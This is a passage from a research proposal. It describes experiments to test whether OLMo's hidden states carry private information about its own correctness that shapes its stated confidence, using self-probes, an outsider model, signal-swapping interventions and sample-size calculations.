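The results would be evidence of private information only if the self-probe outperformed the outsider. If it outperformed the output baseline, that would show that it detects information missing from OLMo's answers, but self-monitoring doesn't require such information.

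The outsider should get only the text available at the point where the self-probe reads, so it should get the answer only when the self-probe reads after the answer. The researchers would also reverse the roles to predict Apertus's errors, then average the two results to cancel any general difference in skill.

### Testing the signal where the explanations differ

The researchers would first compare the self-probe with the outsider on questions that only one model gets right. This test favors the self-probe, because any sign that Apertus will succeed misleads the outsider.

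A balanced set would remove this bias. It would contain equal numbers of questions that both models get right, both get wrong, only OLMo gets right and only Apertus gets right. Apertus's success would then be unrelated to OLMo's, so a probe that detected only Apertus's success would score 0.5 instead of 0. The researchers could also train on this set, which they can't safely do with disagreements alone. If the self-probe leads on the disagreements but not on the balanced set, the bias probably explains the lead.

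The self-probe compares a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The right answer is usually more common, so a consistency signal would often succeed too. To rule this out, the researchers should use pairs in which the wrong answer is at least as common as the right one. The outsider reads the same attempts, since their wording may reveal which is right.

To test whether the self-probe detects confident errors, the researchers would take questions on which OLMo gives the same answer all twenty times and compare the wrong answers with the right ones. Output consistency would score exactly 0.5, or chance, because it is the same for every question. An outsider may do well, because a second model can often recognise the first one's mistakes, so the self-probe has to beat both chance and the outsider.

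### Changing the signal and measuring the report

Ashuach's group suggests steering the signal to see whether this changes how often the model is right. That would show whether the signal affects the model's answers, but not whether it affects what the model reports about them.

Showing that steering can raise or lower a model's stated confidence would not decide between the explanations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average stated confidence rises roughly in line with the strength of steering, but a model could respond this way even if its confidence carried no information about its accuracy.

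A more informative intervention is to exchange the signal between questions. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let h_i and h_j be the hidden states for two questions. The researchers would replace h_i with:

h_i′ = h_i + (w·h_j − w·h_i) w

This gives question i the signal value of question j and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Over many questions, the signal takes the same values as before, but they no longer match the questions that produced them.

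The worked example with 1,000 questions shows why this helps. The model is right 70% of the time when the signal is high and 50% when it is low, and it states those figures as its confidence. The last column gives the Brier score after refitting the stated numbers to the actual success rates.

| Intervention | Stated confidence | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | After refitting |
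|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.604 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Raise confidence everywhere | 80% / 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.604 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Exchange signals at random | 70% / 50%, on the wrong questions | 60% | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Both interventions raise the calibration error to 0.10. Refitting repairs the damage from raising confidence everywhere, because the order of the answers hasn't changed, but not the damage from the exchange, which destroyed the information while leaving the average confidence at 60%.

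If the exchanges pair questions at random, they could still be transferring public difficulty. The decisive version exchanges signals only between questions to which the outsider assigns about the same chance of success. The paired questions then differ much less in how fame, topic and general difficulty affect the expected result, so most of what the exchange transfers is information the outsider lacks. If OLMo's stated confidence becomes less informative after the exchange, it depended on that private information.

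The exchange needs several precautions:

- OLMo should answer first, without any intervention. The researchers then put the answer in a new prompt and exchange signals only after it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a direction throughout a conversation and found that this also changed the models' first answers, so it could compare only questions answered correctly both with and without the direction.
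- Random directions should receive changes of the same size. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) improved calibration with training that used a set of directions related to ambiguity, but the same training with random directions also improved it, though by less.
- The measure of confidence should use the probabilities of all the possible ratings, and not just the rating the model chooses. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), upward steering looked weaker than it was because many ratings were already near the top of a scale from 0 to 9.
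- If the researchers also steer, they should report results at every strength. Zhao and colleagues found that calibration usually improved up to a moderate strength, then levelled off or got worse.

The researchers would repeat the exchange to test whether it changes the model's decision to abstain, since a signal that affects only a numerical rating may reflect how the model uses the scale. They should also exchange the whole hidden state at the same position. If the reports still don't change, the researchers are probably intervening in the wrong place, and the failure of the narrower exchange is weak evidence against the signal's influence on the reports.

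### Comparing the base model with its assistant

Running the full experiment on both the base and post-trained versions of the model could show which stage of training produces the signal and which stage leads the model to use it. The base model would need worked examples in the prompt to state its confidence in a consistent format.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made this kind of comparison for two other judgements, using six base models and their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, probes again did very well. Several base models answered badly, but post-training fixed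 their answers.

OLMo might therefore have the signal before post-training and then either learn to use it or stop using it. It might also use the signal in reverse, reporting higher confidence when the signal indicates greater difficulty. Exchanging signals would then make its confidence more informative by breaking a misleading connection, so the analysis has to allow for changes in either direction.

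If the two versions differ, the researchers could join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. Laubrock used it to trace the change in authorship judgements to the early layers of two models, so the last few layers alone didn't cause the change.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes the researchers have fixed the signal's position and direction in advance. "Present but unused" means OLMo has private information about its correctness that does not affect its reports.

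| Test | Noise | Question difficulty | Consistency alone | Present but unused | Partial self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probe on new questions | Chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Self-probe against outsider, on disagreements and the balanced set | No lead | No lead | Possible lead | Lead | Lead |
| Right and wrong attempts, where the wrong answer is at least as common | Chance | Chance | Chance or worse | Right attempt higher | Right attempt higher |
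| Repeated errors against repeated right answers | Chance | No lead over outsider | Chance | Lead over outsider | Lead over outsider |
| Exchange between questions the outsider rates alike | No specific effect | No specific effect | Possible loss of information | No specific effect | Reports lose information |

The last column describes self-monitoring that goes beyond consistency. Consistency alone could still meet the definition of partial self-monitoring if an outsider can't predict how consistent OLMo's answers will be and OLMo uses that information in its reports. OLMo would then be monitoring only how settled its answers are.

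The results may not match any single column. For instance, OLMo might pass every test on facts and none on mathematics, which would support the hypothesis for facts only. A private signal might also be only a small part of what OLMo uses, so the exchange would remove only a little of the information in its reports.

### How many questions it needs

A small experiment could easily miss a real difference. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. With A for the AUROC, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones, it is:

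SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Q₁ is the chance that two random right answers both score higher than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than both of two random wrong ones. Q₁ is approximately A / (2 − A), and Q₂ is approximately 2A² / (1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.65, Q₁ is 0.4815, Q₂ is 0.5121 and A² is 0.4225. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

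SE² = (0.2275 + 99 × 0.0590 + 99 × 0.0896) / 10,000 = 0.00149

The standard error is 0.039, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.73. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but normally distributed scores give almost the same result.

The self-probe and the outsider are tested on the same questions, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation r between them, the standard error of the difference is:

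SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

If both standard errors are 0.039 and r is 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 0.039. A true gap of 0.05 is then only 1.3 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about one time in four.

The experiment will detect the gap 80% of the time if the gap is 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error must fall to 0.018. In larger samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, SE² is about 0.1486 divided by the number in each group. The experiment therefore needs about 467 right and 467 wrong answers, or about 930 questions on which the models disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of all questions, it needs about 4,700 questions in total. A fifth is a reasonable guess because Ashuach and colleagues report factual disagreement rates from 16% to 24%.

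For AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84 and a correlation of 0.5, *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives 517 cases per group, while the method above gives 480. The difference probably arises because the paper's 0.5 is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which produces a slightly lower correlation between the AUROCs. Planning for 1,000 disagreements and 5,000 questions would allow for the larger figure.

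The experiment needs about 370 disagreements if the correlation is r = 0.8 but nearly 1,900 if r = 0, so the pilot should estimate the correlation. The number also depends on OLMo's accuracy. If OLMo were right on 90% of the disagreements, the same precision would take more than twice as many questions.

A gap of 0.05 is also optimistic, because Ashuach's group found layer-averaged gaps of only 0.015 to 0.034. A gap of 0.025 at an AUROC of 0.55 is closer to their results, and the same calculation then gives about 4,100 disagreements, or 20,700 questions. Their three factual datasets together contain about 24,000 questions, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

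If the self-probe picks the right attempt 55% of the time, detecting this with 80% power requires one pair of attempts from each of about 780 questions. Showing that the probe beats an outsider on these pairs would require more. Once the data exist, the researchers can replace the formula with a bootstrap test that resamples both predictors' scores together, such as the one in *pROC*, a software package for comparing AUROCs, but they should resample whole questions.

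### What the experiment could miss

A linear probe may miss a signal that the model stores in a more complicated form. Small neural networks would detect some of these signals. One could also fine-tune both OLMo and Apertus to predict OLMo's success, which lets each model use everything it represents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted how models behave, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Even with these methods, finding no advantage for OLMo would not prove that it has none.

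Removing a signal completely is harder than swapping it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried two ways of erasing information about correctness from five models. One method removed a single learned direction, and the probes fell to chance. The other removed 32 directions one after another, but the probes' AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. Some of the information may therefore survive removal. Erasing a direction also shows only that the probe needs it, not that the model does.

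Removing a signal can also disrupt other processing in the model. Kumaran and colleagues warn that the average state used in ablation does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". The model may report differently because the state is unlike anything it normally processes. Exchanging real signal values reduces this risk but can still create unusual combinations, so the researchers should check that the model performs normally on unrelated tasks.

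Adjusting a model's activations along a probe's direction may also be a poor way to change its behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction to steer its model towards right answers, and none worked consistently. If the exchange has no effect, OLMo might still use the same information through a direction the probe didn't find. A clear loss of information after the exchange would therefore be much stronger evidence than no change.

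Outsiders can't run this experiment on the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't give access to hidden states. In a pilot study, Laubrock tested four such models only through their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-generated, yet its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Tests like this can reveal useful information that a model's yes-or-no answers leave out, but not whether that information is private or how the model uses it. The developers could run the full experiment themselves. Until they do, it is unclear whether results from a seven-billion-parameter model apply to much larger ones.
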